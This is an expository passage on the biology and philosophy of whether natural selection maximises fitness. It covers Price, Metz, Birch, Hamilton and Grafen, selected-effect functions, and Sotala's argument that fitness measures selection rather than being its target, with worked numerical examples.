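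Both are right about the arithmetic, and they differ less than it seems on whether selection has a target. Price complained of a "shifting standard" of fitness and hoped for a theorem about improvement by a fixed one. Grafen thinks this hope is an illusion, because a new competitor or disease changes what counts as good design. He concludes that selection improves fitness, and deliberately leaves aside the stronger claim that organisms end up maximising it. So even the theorem's strongest defender describes only a direction of improvement at each moment, without a fixed scale on which later populations must score higher than earlier ones.

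Kokko (2021), in *The stagnation paradox*, points out that if selection steadily raised population growth rates, sharks and ginkgoes should have had very low growth rates in the Triassic, which nobody believes. She imagines a million individuals of an old type competing with a million of a new type that is 1.7 times as fit, in a place with room for two million. After one round, there are about 741,000 of the old type and 1,259,000 of the new. Once the old type has gone, each member of the new type just replaces itself, so an observer arriving then would measure a mean fitness of 1.

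Kokko describes a similar case in a long-running experiment on *Escherichia coli*. The evolved bacteria generally outnumbered their ancestors when the two grew together. Grown separately, the evolved populations yielded fewer cells than the ancestors did, partly because their cells were larger. "Fitter" here means better at competing with the ancestor under the experiment's conditions.

### More than one gene

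Mean fitness can fall even when no type's fitness depends on how common it is. In 1964, P. A. P. Moran built a model with two genetic loci (positions on the chromosomes) in which each genotype had a constant fitness, yet mean fitness fell and the population settled far from any fitness peak. Birch reports that Moran took this to refute the whole idea of an adaptive landscape, and that later work by Ewens and Samuel Karlin reinforced his conclusion.

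A simpler case than Moran's shows how this can happen. Suppose an organism has one copy of each of two genes, and the combinations AB and ab leave two offspring while Ab and aB leave one. A population that is half AB and half ab has a mean fitness of 2. If the organisms mate at random and the two genes are inherited independently, a quarter of the next generation will be Ab or aB, and mean fitness will be 1.75. Selection favours AB and ab, which make up 75% of this generation but contribute 86% of the genes passed to the following one. But mating breaks up many of these combinations, so only 68% of the following generation is AB or ab, and mean fitness falls to 1.68.

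Selection increased fitness here, but the reshuffling of genes during inheritance reversed the increase. Grafen can therefore accept Moran's result, since he doesn't count the effects of reshuffling as selection. The result is a bigger problem for anyone who says that evolution as a whole has a goal, because evolution includes inheritance.

### When evolution does optimise something

Despite these counterexamples, evolution does maximise something under some conditions, and Metz, Mylius and Diekmann (1996) worked out exactly which ones in *When Does Evolution Optimize?* They define fitness as ρ(X, E), the long-run growth rate of a rare type X in an environment E, which includes the other organisms that affect X. An established population that neither grows nor shrinks in the long run has ρ = 0 in the environment it creates. A new type can invade if its ρ is above zero in that environment.

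Metz and colleagues call a function ψ of the type alone an "optimisation principle" if evolution maximises it whatever limits there are on the available types. They prove that one exists if and only if there is also a function φ of the environment alone such that

ρ(X, E) has the same sign as ψ(X) + φ(E).

In other words, it must be possible to score every type on one scale and every environment on another, so that a type grows whenever its score is high enough for its environment. This is impossible in rock-paper-scissors, where rock invades scissors, scissors invades paper and paper invades rock, because each type would have to score higher than itself.

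The trees and bushes do have an optimisation principle, provided that crowding holds numbers steady by scaling down every plant's fitness by the same factor. Selection maximises the constant in a type's fitness formula, which is 4 for bushes and 4.5 for trees. This constant is the fitness a plant would have on land without trees, although no plant in a forest has that fitness.

Metz and colleagues also show that wherever evolution maximises such a score, it minimises the quality of the environment, as measured by φ. They call this a "Verelendungs principle", from the German for impoverishment. In one of their examples, birds compete for a limited number of nest sites, and only birds with a site can breed. Suppose there are 100 sites, half of all birds survive the winter, and each breeding bird raises three young. The population settles at 200 birds looking for a site each spring. A mutant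 that raises five young multiplies by 1.5 each year while it is rare. Once it has taken over, 300 birds look for the same 100 sites, and each bird on average just replaces itself, as before. The number of young per nest has risen to a maximum, while the chance of getting a nest has fallen from a half to a third.

Metz and colleagues regard such cases as special, and suspect that optimisation principles are common in published models mainly because modellers set up their models that way. In the later version of their paper, *When does evolution optimize?* (2008), they conclude that the approach works only when the feedback between a population and its environment is of a particularly simple kind. Rohr and Loeuille (2022) cite this among several results showing that evolution rarely optimises. The theorem also assumes that mutation eventually overcomes any genetic obstacle, so inheritance of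 the kind that Moran studied could prevent optimisation even where the ecology allows it.

### Birch's four readings

"Selection maximises fitness" can be a claim about the population's mean or about individual organisms. It can also be about where evolution stops or about the direction in which it moves. Birch combines these two distinctions into four claims:

| Reading | Claim | Birch's verdict |
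|---|---|---|
| MAX-A (mean fitness, equilibrium) | A population is at a stable genetic equilibrium if and only if its mean fitness is at a maximum | Holds only under very special conditions |
| MAX-B (mean fitness, change) | Away from equilibrium, selection reliably drives the population towards higher mean fitness | Holds only under very special conditions, and Fisher's theorem doesn't rescue it |
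| MAX-C (individual fitness, equilibrium) | A population is at a stable genetic equilibrium if and only if every organism has the feasible traits that maximise its own fitness | Theory supports it only with added assumptions about the environment and the genes |
| MAX-D (individual fitness, change) | Away from equilibrium, selection reliably drives the population towards the point where every organism has those traits | Theory doesn't establish it, and how often it holds is an empirical question |

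In the plant example, mean fitness falls to its minimum and stays there, so MAX-A and MAX-B fail. But in a forest a tree leaves 1.5 offspring and a bush would leave only 1, so every plant is doing as well as it can given what the others are doing, and MAX-C and MAX-D hold. This is why Birch thinks the individual readings have an advantage where organisms compete with one another.

MAX-C and MAX-D also have counterexamples. People with one copy of the sickle-cell gene variant resist malaria, while people with two copies have sickle-cell anaemia and people with none are more vulnerable to malaria. Even if everyone had one copy, random mating would give a quarter of the children two copies and a quarter none. The population settles at a stable mixture in which many people do not have the fittest traits, contrary to MAX-C. Rock-paper-scissors dynamics are also a problem for MAX-D, because each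 type replaces the last without bringing the population closer to an optimum.

Peter Hammerstein's "streetcar theory" offers a way to save MAX-C. He compares an evolving population to a streetcar that makes several temporary stops before its final one. The sickle-cell mixture would be a temporary stop, because a mutation that gave resistance to malaria without the risk of anaemia could upset it. At the final stop, no organism could do better by having different traits. Birch accepts that a population might reach this stop, but only if selection on the trait stays the same for long enough and the genes are malleable enough. Neither condition can be established by theory alone. He also argues that Grafen's attempt to prove a link between selection and individual maximisation establishes neither MAX-C nor MAX-D.

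Birch concludes that population genetics doesn't support any of the four claims as a universal principle, though he thinks it would be hasty to call them all false. Only MAX-A and MAX-B describe something that the population as a whole might be aiming at, which also matters for a misalignment claim. MAX-C and MAX-D describe the organisms that selection produces. If they were true, those organisms would act as if they were pursuing fitness, whereas a premise of the argument from evolution is that humans don't.

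### Several measures of fitness

So far, "fitness" has meant the number of offspring in some passages and a growth rate in others. Biologists use both, along with several other measures. In *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models*, Smith, Doulcier and colleagues explain that modellers usually start with short-term quantities, such as birth and death rates, and derive a long-term one from them, such as the chance that a mutation will spread through the whole population. Modellers derive different measures to answer different questions, and these measures do not always rank types in the same order.

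Suppose a slow type has a birth rate of 0.2 per individual per year and a death rate of 0.1, while a fast type has rates of 0.6 and 0.4. Expected lifetime offspring is the birth rate divided by the death rate, which is 2 for the slow type and 1.5 for the fast one. The growth rate is the birth rate minus the death rate, which is 0.1 for the slow type and 0.2 for the fast one. Which type is fitter therefore depends on whether fitness is measured by lifetime offspring or by growth rate.

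The right measure of fitness depends on what stops the population from growing. If crowding adds the same death rate to both types, the fast type wins, because it can still grow when the slow type is only holding steady. If crowding cuts both birth rates by the same proportion, the slow type wins. When birth rates have fallen by half, the slow type can still replace itself, but the fast type shrinks because its birth rate is 0.3 and its death rate is 0.4.

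Metz and colleagues model animals that have more young per year if they mature later, but risk dying before they breed. With yearly death rates of 0.25 for juveniles and 0.5 for adults, their formulas give a best age at maturity of 5 years if crowding reduces births, about 3.6 if it raises everyone's death rate equally, and about 3.2 if it raises only the juvenile death rate. An observer who knew everything about the animals except how crowding affected them could not work out which age selection favoured.

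Chance also makes it harder to say what selection maximises. For example, an annual plant might have seeds that either germinate or wait in the soil, where none die. A seed that germinates produces four seeds in a good year and none in a drought, and the two kinds of year are equally common. If all the seeds germinate, their average number of descendants after a year is 2, the highest possible, but the first drought wipes out the line. If a third of them germinate each year, the average is only 4/3, but the line doubles in a good year and shrinks to two thirds in a drought, so it grows over time. This more cautious strategy has the higher long-run growth rate, which is the usual measure here. In a similar model, Smith and colleagues found that the strategy most likely to take over a finite population had an even lower germination rate, because a strategy with smaller swings in numbers is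 less likely to die out by accident.

Specifying the ecology resolves part of the disagreement between measures of fitness, because the way crowding acts determines whether lifetime offspring or growth rate predicts which type wins. The rest remains because the measures answer different questions, such as how fast a type will spread and how likely it is to survive at all. *Measured, modeled, and causal conceptions of fitness* (2012) argues that the underlying differences between types can be objective even though researchers' questions and methods affect which measure they use. Still, "fitness" doesn't name one quantity that selection maximises in every population, and Smith and colleagues explicitly decline to claim that selection maximises any of these measures. Anyone who takes fitness as the target therefore has to say which measure they mean, in which ecology and over what period.

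### Maximisation as an approximation

Ecologists who assume maximisation have some justification. In models with a single gene, random mating, constant fitnesses and selection only on survival, mean fitness rises, and the stable equilibria are maxima of mean fitness. Sotala's example of dark moths spreading in a sooty city fits this pattern if each colour's survival does not depend on how common it is.

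The genetic complications can also be small. In Grafen's example with three genotypes and random mating, genetic reshuffling removed about a third of the gain from selection in the first generation, but changed the gain by only about 1% from the second generation on. Grafen argues that such effects have no consistent direction, because for every genetic system in which they help an adaptation spread, there is another in which they hinder it equally. They are therefore unlikely to explain complex organs, which selection might still build despite them.

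The approximation is much worse when organisms compete with one another. In the plant example, the extra shade reduced mean fitness in every generation, and this effect was six times as large as the increase from selection. Someone who predicted rising mean fitness would be wrong from the start, and increasingly so, but could correctly predict that each plant would end up with the form that served it best, given its neighbours. Behavioural ecologists mostly use this individual version of the assumption, so the failure does their work less harm than it might appear to.

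Birch suggests reversing the sceptics' argument, which is that maximised fitness must be rare because selection maximises fitness only under special conditions, and those conditions are rare. Biologists have found traits that come close to maximising fitness among the feasible alternatives. If selection produced these traits, one possible explanation is that the special conditions held, at least roughly, while they evolved. That would be a hypothesis about past mating systems, environments and genes, which biologists could test. This approach requires evidence of maximisation for each trait separately. A biologist who shows that a bird lays close to the best number of eggs has learned something about how selection acted on egg-laying, but can't assume the same of the bird's song.

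## Whether organisms are built to pursue inclusive fitness

Even if selection maximises nothing for a population as a whole, each organism might still look designed to maximise something. In the case of the trees and bushes, mean fitness collapsed while every plant had the form that served it best. Biologists who study behaviour mostly assume something like this. They work out what an animal would do if it were trying to maximise some quantity, then check whether the animal does it. The usual candidate is inclusive fitness, which is also the quantity in the argument from evolution.

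### Hamilton's rule

The quantity can't simply be an animal's own offspring, because some animals give up offspring to help relatives. W. D. Hamilton worked out in 1964 when selection favours this. Suppose an act costs an animal c offspring and gives a relative b extra offspring, and let r be the relatedness between them. Selection favours the act if

rb > c.

Suppose a bird can raise one fewer chick so that her full sister can raise three more. Their relatedness r is 1/2 and the benefit b is 3, so rb is 1.5, more than the cost of 1, and a rare gene for helping spreads. Counting copies of the gene gives the same result. Each of the bird's own chicks would have had a 1/2 chance of inheriting it, so she loses half a copy on average. Her sister has a 1/2 chance of carrying the gene and, if she does, passes it to half her chicks, so the three extra chicks carry 3/4 of a copy on average. If the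 sister could raise only 1.5 more chicks, rb would be 0.75 and the gene would decline.

Inclusive fitness turns this rule into a property of an individual. Hamilton's definition starts with the individual's actual offspring, removes the effects of neighbours' help or harm, and adds the individual's own effects on its neighbours' offspring, weighted by relatedness. Removing the neighbours' effects prevents double counting. A helper's sister is often a helper too, so in the case with 1.5 extra chicks she gives back 0.75 of a chick on average. An observer who counted both the help the bird received and the help she gave would get 0.75 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.5, and would wrongly predict that helping spreads. *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* (Wild and West, 2026) shows that this mistake changes the condition for full siblings from b/2 > c to b > c.

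Wild and West also state that natural selection can maximise a quantity only if individual organisms control it and selection favours genes that increase it. A bird's total number of chicks fails the first condition, because it depends partly on whether her sister helps her. The part of that number she does control fails the second, because it falls when she helps her sister, even where selection favours helping. Inclusive fitness meets both conditions, at least in simple cases like this one.

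Birch (2017), in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, gives a further reason for choosing inclusive fitness. Selection might first improve how well an animal feeds itself, then how much food it gives to relatives, and then how efficiently it gives that food. In the middle stage, selection favours mutations that reduce the animal's own reproduction. But at every stage, the favoured mutations raise its inclusive fitness compared with the type they replace. Inclusive fitness can therefore serve as a single standard of improvement for the whole process, which Price found lacking in Fisher's theorem, though it applies to only one small change at a time.

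### Formal Darwinism

Formal Darwinism is Alan Grafen's attempt to prove that selection leads organisms to act as if they were maximising fitness. In *The simplest formal argument for fitness optimization*, Grafen (2008) calls the search for rising mean fitness a "false trail". Biologists who assume optimisation ask which of the phenotypes (bodily forms or behaviours) available to an individual would serve it best, so examples of falling mean fitness are not evidence against that assumption.

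The project joins two pieces of mathematics. One is the Price equation, applied to genes. If inheritance is fair and there is no mutation, the transmission term is zero on average, and the expected change in a gene's frequency is its covariance with fitness divided by mean fitness. The other is an "optimisation programme", a tool that economists use to describe rational choice:

maximise f(φ), where φ is any member of Φ.

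Φ is the set of phenotypes that an individual could have, and f(φ) is how successful phenotype φ would be. The programme contains no genes and no population. It defines a problem but leaves open whether any organism solves it. Suppose an asexual insect can lay four, five or six eggs, of which an average of 2, 3 and 2.5 survive, respectively. Then Φ contains the three clutch sizes, f is the average number of survivors, and the solution is five eggs.

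To connect the two pieces, Grafen defines two conditions. There is "scope for selection" if some possible gene would change in frequency, including a hypothetical gene that happened to mark out the fitter individuals. There is "potential for selection" if some phenotype in Φ would spread once an individual had it. Four links follow:

1. If every individual has the best phenotype, there is neither scope nor potential for selection. This is the case when all the insects lay five eggs.
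2. If all individuals do equally badly, there is no scope for selection but there is potential. When all the insects lay four eggs, nothing changes until a mutant lays five.
3. If individuals differ in success, there is scope for selection, and each gene's frequency changes by its covariance with relative fitness. When half the insects lay four eggs and half lay five, the covariance is 0.25 and mean fitness is 2.5, so the share that lay five rises by 0.1, from 50% to 60%.
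4. If there is neither scope nor potential for selection, every individual has the best phenotype.

Grafen (2006), in *Optimization of inclusive fitness*, proves the same links for social behaviour, with inclusive fitness in place of the number of offspring. An organism that solved this programme would behave as if it started with correct probabilities for the situations it might face, updated them by Bayes' rule as it observed more, and chose the action with the best average result. The proof concerns what organisms do, so an insect that followed fixed rules could solve the programme without calculating any of this.

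Grafen reads the links as showing that selection always changes gene frequencies in the direction of greater inclusive fitness, and that when no feasible mutation can spread, every individual is maximising its inclusive fitness. He adds that genetic complications can stop inclusive fitness from rising. The result also requires the strong assumptions that all individuals face the same set of problems, that fitness does not depend on how common each type is, and that the effects of different neighbours on an individual simply add up.

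### What the links leave open

Birch objects that the absence of scope and potential for selection is not the same as a stable equilibrium. The sickle-cell mixture is stable, yet people in it differ in fitness, so there is scope for selection. If everybody had one copy of the sickle-cell variant, there would be no scope or potential for selection, but their children would have zero, one or two copies. Hammerstein's streetcar theory can't answer this objection, because it relies on new mutations to remove genetic obstacles and Grafen's model, as Birch notes, assumes no new mutations.

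The links also don't show that a population gets closer to the best phenotype. Birch points out that they hold just as well in rock-paper-scissors cycles. Okasha and Paternotte (2014), in *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links*, point out that the links would still be true if two assumptions behavioural ecologists make failed everywhere: that development allows a wide range of phenotypes, and that genetics doesn't keep the best one from taking over.

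Grafen has described cases like the sickle-cell variant as exceptional. Okasha and Paternotte ask how he knows this, since genes commonly interact. The success of research that assumes optimisation might show that such cases are rare, but then that success would justify the assumption without the links. In his reply to commentators, *The formal darwinism project in outline* (2014), Grafen admitted some overselling, rejected every claim of serious technical error, and left open whether an optimisation programme is the right way to represent design.

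The links are still useful, though the critics are right about what they prove. Okasha and Paternotte suggest treating them as axioms that any measure of fitness must satisfy. Link 3 alone determines the maximand (the quantity to be maximised) up to an added constant, so any two quantities that satisfy it would rank phenotypes in the same way. Where the assumptions hold, the links identify the criterion by which selection favours some phenotypes over others. They don't show whether real organisms come close to meeting that criterion, which biologists have to find out by studying them.

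### The dispute over inclusive fitness

Some critics think inclusive fitness is the wrong standard even in principle. Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and E. O. Wilson attacked it in 2010, and Benjamin Allen, Nowak and Wilson developed the criticism in 2013. Nobody in this dispute denies that animals evolve to help relatives. Birch distinguishes the critics' objection to Hamilton's rule from their objection to inclusive fitness as a property of individuals.

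In its most general form, Hamilton's rule can't fail, because researchers calculate r, b and c from the same data that already determine the change in the trait. Allen and colleagues conclude that this version predicts nothing and does not identify causes. They imagine a "hanger-on" trait that makes animals seek out successful companions. The calculated b would be positive, as if the hangers-on were helping their companions, although they had only chosen successful ones. Birch accepts the criticism but thinks the rule still helps to classify explanations. For example, if a trait spreads although it reduces its bearers' own reproduction, the explanation must involve either benefits to relatives or something other than selection between organisms.

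van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, proposes a family of nested rules instead, with the simplest for traits that have no social effects and more complicated ones for complicated interactions. A commentary, *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, notes that this version doesn't predict the outcome of selection either. Its advantage is that researchers can choose a rule that fits the interaction they are studying.

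The objection to inclusive fitness itself matters more here, because whatever an organism appears to pursue must be a property of individuals. Inclusive fitness credits offspring to the animals responsible for them, which is possible only if each animal's reproductive success can be written as a sum of separate contributions. Grafen concedes that this additivity is "not in general a realistic assumption" and gives an example from social insects in which sisters found nests together. A female can have two daughters of her own, or help her sister to have four daughters instead of two. The relatedness between the sisters is 3/4, so by a count of daughters she gives up 2 and gains 1.5, and should not help. But a daughter's value can depend on how many sisters she has. If two daughters have a 10% chance of founding a nest and four have a 60% chance, then by a count of nests the female gives up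 0.1 and gains 3/4 of 0.5, or 0.375, so she should help.

Inclusive fitness also requires that an individual's contribution to another's fitness depend only on the contributor's own genes. In Birch's counterexample, an alarm call reveals the caller's position to a predator, so an animal that has just called may benefit less from a neighbour's call. The value of that call then depends on the recipient as well as the caller. Allen and Nowak conclude that "there is no inclusive fitness at the level of the individual".

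Defenders mostly reply that the assumptions are nearly true when mutations have small effects. Suppose most animals call with probability 0.30 and a mutant calls with probability 0.31. The mutation's direct effects on callers and listeners are proportional to the difference, 0.01. The troublesome interaction between two mutants is proportional to the square of that difference, 0.0001, which is small enough to ignore. Birch traces the focus on small changes to Fisher, who compared an evolving organism to a microscope slightly out of focus. A tiny random turn of the knob has almost a 50% chance of improving the focus, but a large turn will probably overshoot. However, H. Allen Orr later showed that the early steps towards an optimum are typically larger than Fisher thought, so the approximation should be most reliable for fine-tuning traits that already work well.

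Andy Gardner and Stuart West are among the firmest defenders of inclusive fitness. Gardner (2019) argues that thinking of organisms as agents with goals helps biologists notice patterns and derive predictions that they would miss if they thought only about gene frequencies. Levin and Grafen (2019), in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, accept that other quantities predict changes in gene frequency in a wider range of models, but defend inclusive fitness as a practical framework. These are good reasons for biologists to use the concept, but they don't show that evolution has one exact objective.

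In the most recent challenge, Fromhage and Jennions imagine a species that breeds in pairs, in which one partner can have two offspring only if the other helps. If inclusive fitness excludes all the offspring an individual owes to help from others, the breeder scores 0 and the helper scores 2r, so selection should favour helping over breeding, which is absurd. They propose "folk inclusive fitness", which includes those offspring. Wild and West reply that the definition of inclusive fitness excludes only the help that departs from the population average. An individual that becomes slightly more likely to help loses offspring at a rate of 2 and gains 2r through its partner. Since r is less than 1, selection favours breeding. Wild and West also show that under weak selection one can handle joint benefits by dividing them equally between the partners. Their reply answers this challenge, but it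 still depends on small effects or on further rules for dividing credit.

Organisms may maximise something even when fitness effects are not additive. *Fitness, inclusive fitness, and optimization* shows that one can still define a function of an individual's phenotype whose slope is proportional to Hamilton's inclusive-fitness effect. But this function is the same as fitness or fecundity only when the effects are additive. Otherwise, "inclusive fitness" describes the direction in which the function increases, not the quantity being maximised.

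### Genes that spread at the organism's expense

In the examples so far, every gene in an organism benefited from the same behaviour. In the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, some males carry an X chromosome with genes that disrupt the development of sperm carrying a Y. Okasha notes that these males produce far fewer working sperm than normal males. Suppose a normal male fathers 50 sons and 50 daughters, while a male with the sperm-killing X fathers 70 daughters and no sons. The second male has 30 fewer offspring, but his X chromosome passes to 70 offspring instead of 50, so it can spread. Biologists call this meiotic drive, in which a gene gets into more than its fair share of sperm or eggs.

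Genes can favour different behaviour even without killing sperm, because they follow different routes from parents to children. Grafen gives the relatednesses for humans, which the table combines with a count of the children who matter to each group of genes in a father of three sons and five daughters:

| Genes | Children who inherit them from this father | Relatedness of a woman to her full sister | Relatedness of a woman to her full brother |
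|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chromosomes (autosomes) | 8 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| X chromosome | 5 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Y chromosome | 3 | undefined | undefined |
| Mitochondria | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose that if a woman has one fewer child, her full sister has 1.5 more on average. Using the sisters' relatedness for autosomal genes, rb − c is −0.25, so selection on those genes opposes the sacrifice. It is +0.125 for X-linked genes and +0.5 for mitochondrial genes, so selection on those genes favours the sacrifice. "Her inclusive fitness" therefore has three values, not all of the same sign.

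Even genes on the same chromosome can differ in their relatedness to a family member if their effects depend on which parent they came from. A gene inherited from the mother has a relatedness of 1/2 to a half-sibling with the same mother, while a gene inherited from the father has a relatedness of 0. Only a gene that acts the same way whichever parent it came from has the textbook value of 1/4.

Grafen answers that the largest group of genes usually prevails. Building a complicated organ takes many genes, and in humans most of them are on the autosomes. Selection also favours autosomal genes that suppress genes outside this group, since the sperm-killing X in the example leaves the male with 30% fewer offspring to inherit them. This justifies speaking of a single maximand for most purposes, but only because the autosomal genes are more numerous and succeed in suppressing the others, and an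 organism in which suppression fails has no single maximand.

### Organisms as agents and selection as an agent

Okasha thinks biologists should describe an organism as an agent only when it has "unity of purpose", which means that its traits evolved because they contributed to one overall goal, usually the organism's fitness. An ant infected with the liver fluke *Dicrocoelium dendriticum* lacks this unity. By day the ant forages, but every evening it climbs a blade of grass and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it and complete the parasite's life cycle. Okasha says a biologist who treated this ant as a unified agent would not understand what it was doing.

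The philosopher Robert Wilson, reviewing Okasha's *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), doubts that requiring unity of purpose can settle many cases. If a single trait that evolved for another reason were enough to destroy unity, hardly any organism would have it. If unity comes in degrees, it is unclear how much an organism needs. Some plants can't make pollen because of genes in their mitochondria, but one could still describe such a plant as an agent that tolerates a defect. People also have conflicting goals, and we usually still consider them agents. Unity of purpose is probably best understood as a guide to how well it will work to describe an organism as an agent, like the predictive success that justifies the intentional stance.

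As Wilson reports, Okasha's book also separates treating the products of selection as agents from treating selection itself as one. A biologist who says that a cactus grows spines to protect itself is treating a product as an agent, while one who says that selection aims at better cacti is treating the process as an agent. Okasha thinks the first kind of talk is often justified and the second often goes too far. Selection is less unified than a typical organism. It favours both the sperm-killing X and the genes on other chromosomes that disable it, so any goal inferred from what selection favours would have to include both.

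The premise that "evolution optimised humans for inclusive fitness" can be a claim about the process of selection or about the organisms it produced. The first claim is subject to all the difficulties over what selection maximises. The second means roughly that human traits worked together as if to promote inclusive fitness in the environments where they evolved, which could be true even if selection has no goal.

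People could act as if they were maximising inclusive fitness even if none of them ever cared about it. Okasha describes worker honeybees that eat the eggs of other workers. A biologist might say that they want the queen's offspring to be reared instead, but a bee is only responding to its hormones. The word "want" here describes the evolutionary function of the behaviour, not its immediate cause. So evidence that people eat because they are hungry doesn't show that they fail to act as if they were maximising inclusive fitness. Contraception is better evidence of that failure, since it changes what people do as well as what they think about.

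### Functions and malfunctions

Biologists can also ask what each part of an organism is for without ascribing a goal to the whole organism. A heart that quivers without moving blood is malfunctioning, even though nobody intended it to pump. The philosopher Larry Wright suggested in 1973 that a thing's function is the effect that explains why it is there. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed this idea into the theory of selected-effect functions, on which a trait's function is roughly the effect for which selection favoured earlier versions of it. Our ancestors' hearts spread because they pumped blood, not because they thumped, so the heart's function is to pump, and a heart that pumped silently would be healthy.

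This theory gives a standard of failure that nobody needs to hold as a goal. The standard comes from history, so a heart that has never pumped still falls short of it. One might object that history is only a record of what earlier hearts did, and that calling the present heart a failure adds a value judgement. A defender can accept that the theory gives nobody a reason to mind the failure, but it still distinguishes hearts that do what explains why hearts exist from hearts that don't, and this distinction doesn't depend on an observer's wishes.

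The theory allows an animal's goal to differ from the function of its behaviour. Okasha discusses Wright's example of freshwater plankton, which move up and down during the day and so keep the light around them fairly constant. Wright thought the function of this behaviour was to secure oxygen, but Okasha considers protection from predators more likely. An experimenter with a lamp could lead the plankton to a depth that had the right light but also had predators. The plankton would then achieve their goal, in the behavioural sense, but their behaviour would not perform its function.

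A trait's function, however, is a particular effect, not fitness in general. Every trait that selection favoured contributed to fitness, so if fitness were the function, hearts and kidneys would have the same one. The heart of a healthy person who never has children would also be failing, even though it works well. The theory therefore sets a separate standard for each trait, but the argument from evolution requires a single target for the whole person.

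It is not always clear which effect of a trait to count as its function, either. A heart contracts, which moves blood, which supplies oxygen, which keeps the animal alive. Okasha points out that if a later effect in such a chain raises fitness, so do the earlier effects that produce it, and that choosing one of them as "the" function is partly conventional. Sexual desire leads to sex, and sex can lead to conception. When a couple use contraception, their desire performs its function if that function is to bring about sex, but not if it is to bring about conception. Even in the second case, nothing in either person need be malfunctioning, just as healthy lungs don't malfunction when their owner is under water.

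An organism's traits can have functions without all serving the same purpose, because functions belong to individual traits. In some flies, certain genes spread because they killed Y-bearing sperm, so killing those sperm is their function. If a mutation stops the genes from killing sperm, they malfunction, even though the fly has more offspring as a result.

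## The argument that fitness measures selection and is not its target

If functions belong to individual traits, the targets of selection may too. Kaj Sotala defends this view in the 2023 post *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, which is also the source of the peppered moth example. Sotala thinks the first premise of the argument from evolution, that "evolution optimised humans for inclusive fitness", is a shorthand that people have taken literally.

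### Breeding light moths

Sotala imagines a breeder who owns 100 moths and wants lighter ones. One gene controls their colour and comes in a light and a dark variant. The breeder lets all the moths with two light variants breed, three quarters of those with one of each, and half of those with two dark variants. Each breeding moth passes on 100 copies of the gene.

| Variants | Moths | Allowed to breed | Light copies passed on | Dark copies passed on |
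|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two light | 36 | 36 | 3,600 | 0 |
| One of each | 48 | 36 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Two dark | 16 | 8 | 0 | 800 |

The light variant goes from 120 copies to 5,400, so its fitness is 45. The dark variant goes from 80 copies to 2,600, so its fitness is 32.5. Mean fitness also rises, because the breeder accepted 80% of these moths and, if the chosen ones mate at random, will accept about 84% of their offspring by the same rule. Yet Sotala thinks it would be strange to say the breeder was optimising the moths for fitness, because the breeder looked only at their colour.

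Suppose a stricter breeder accepts all the moths with two light variants, half of the mixed ones and none of the dark ones. The fitnesses are then 40 and 15. She wants the same thing as the first breeder, and the gap is wider only because she selects more strongly. Sotala adds that the equations stay the same if birds do the choosing, so it is more informative to say that selection favoured moths whose colour suited their surroundings than that it favoured fit moths.

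Biologists and philosophers had already made the technical part of this claim. *Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) considers four definitions of fitness, including inclusive fitness, and argues that under each one fitness can be understood as a measure of the intensity of selection. One can therefore state the basic theory of evolution without mentioning fitness. In the moth example, it is enough to say that the light variant went from 60% to 67.5% of the copies because the breeder turned away more dark moths.

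### When selection reverses

The breeder might also change her mind. Suppose all her moths are light and all of them breed, until she starts to prefer dark ones and stops half the light moths from breeding. Mean fitness halves immediately, then rises again as dark variants spread. The peppered moths went through two such reversals, first toward dark and then back toward light. Someone who says that selection was "increasing fitness" throughout is using the same phrase for both of these opposite changes.

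In another of Sotala's examples, some bacteria make a toxin and an antidote that protects them from it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cell that makes neither leaves 2 offspring when no toxin is present, and that making each substance reduces that number by 0.1. Toxin-makers spread by killing their unprotected neighbours. Once they have taken over, each leaves 1.8 offspring and there are no unprotected cells left to kill, so cells that make only the antidote spread, because they leave 1.9. When these have replaced the toxin-makers, the antidote is useless too, and cells that make neither substance spread, because they leave 2. Toxin-makers can then invade again, because those cells have no antidote.

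Selection favours the toxin, then opposes it, then favours it again, even if the climate and other outside conditions stay the same. Metz and colleagues proved that no optimisation principle can exist for this kind of rock-paper-scissors cycle. Sotala concludes that evolution selects for traits that are "in an important sense chosen at random", and that we should expect minds to pursue the particular things they were selected to pursue. For example, if selection favoured people who cared about their children, we should expect people to care about their children, and most do.

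### Selection of and selection for

The philosopher Elliott Sober's distinction between selection *of* objects and selection *for* properties helps make this claim more precise. Imagine a box of balls with a sieve across the middle. Only the smallest balls fall through, and they all happen to be green. Shaking the box selects the green balls, but it selects them for being small. Painting a small ball red would not stop it from falling through, but making it bigger would.

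The same test works on the moths. If the light ones happened to have long antennae, there would be selection of long antennae, but trimming a moth's antennae would not affect whether the breeder accepted it, whereas dyeing its wings would. Fitness differs from both traits because nobody can change it without changing something else about the moth or its surroundings. Sober compared fitness to life expectancy. Smoking lowers a person's life expectancy by damaging their lungs, but a low life expectancy does not damage the lungs. On this view, selection cannot be for fitness, which supports Sotala.

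Lewens (2010), in *The natures of selection*, finds an ambiguity in Sober's account. Sober sometimes identifies the force of selection with variation in fitness and sometimes with selection for properties, and his own comparison with life expectancy shows that the two can differ. Suppose half the moths in a population are slow and well camouflaged, half are fast and conspicuous, and both kinds have a fitness of 3. Fitness does not vary, but birds are still selecting for both camouflage and speed, and the two effects cancel out. So fitness measures the net result of selection, which may conceal strong selection for particular traits.

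Lewens also argues that there is no principled way to decide which features of a population count as contributors to fitness, and therefore no non-arbitrary account of what selection is. This is also a problem for Sotala, because anyone who replaces "fitness" with "the traits that selection favoured" has to say which traits these were and how finely to describe them. Selection for caring about one's children might instead be described as selection for caring about any small creature with large eyes that lives in one's home. Both descriptions fit the same history, but only under the second does a person who has a cat instead of a baby show the trait that selection favoured.

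### Which way the causation runs

The most detailed criticism of the post came from a commenter who agreed with most of its biology but called "inclusive fitness is the objective" somewhat sloppy shorthand. The commenter rejected the inference from the breeder to the birds. A breeder could choose light or dark at random, then arrange the moths' circumstances so that moths of the chosen colour were fitter. In the wild, chance sets the environment, and the environment determines which colour is favoured. Either colour becomes common when it helps moths survive and reproduce, so survival and reproduction are closer to what selection optimises than any rule about colour.

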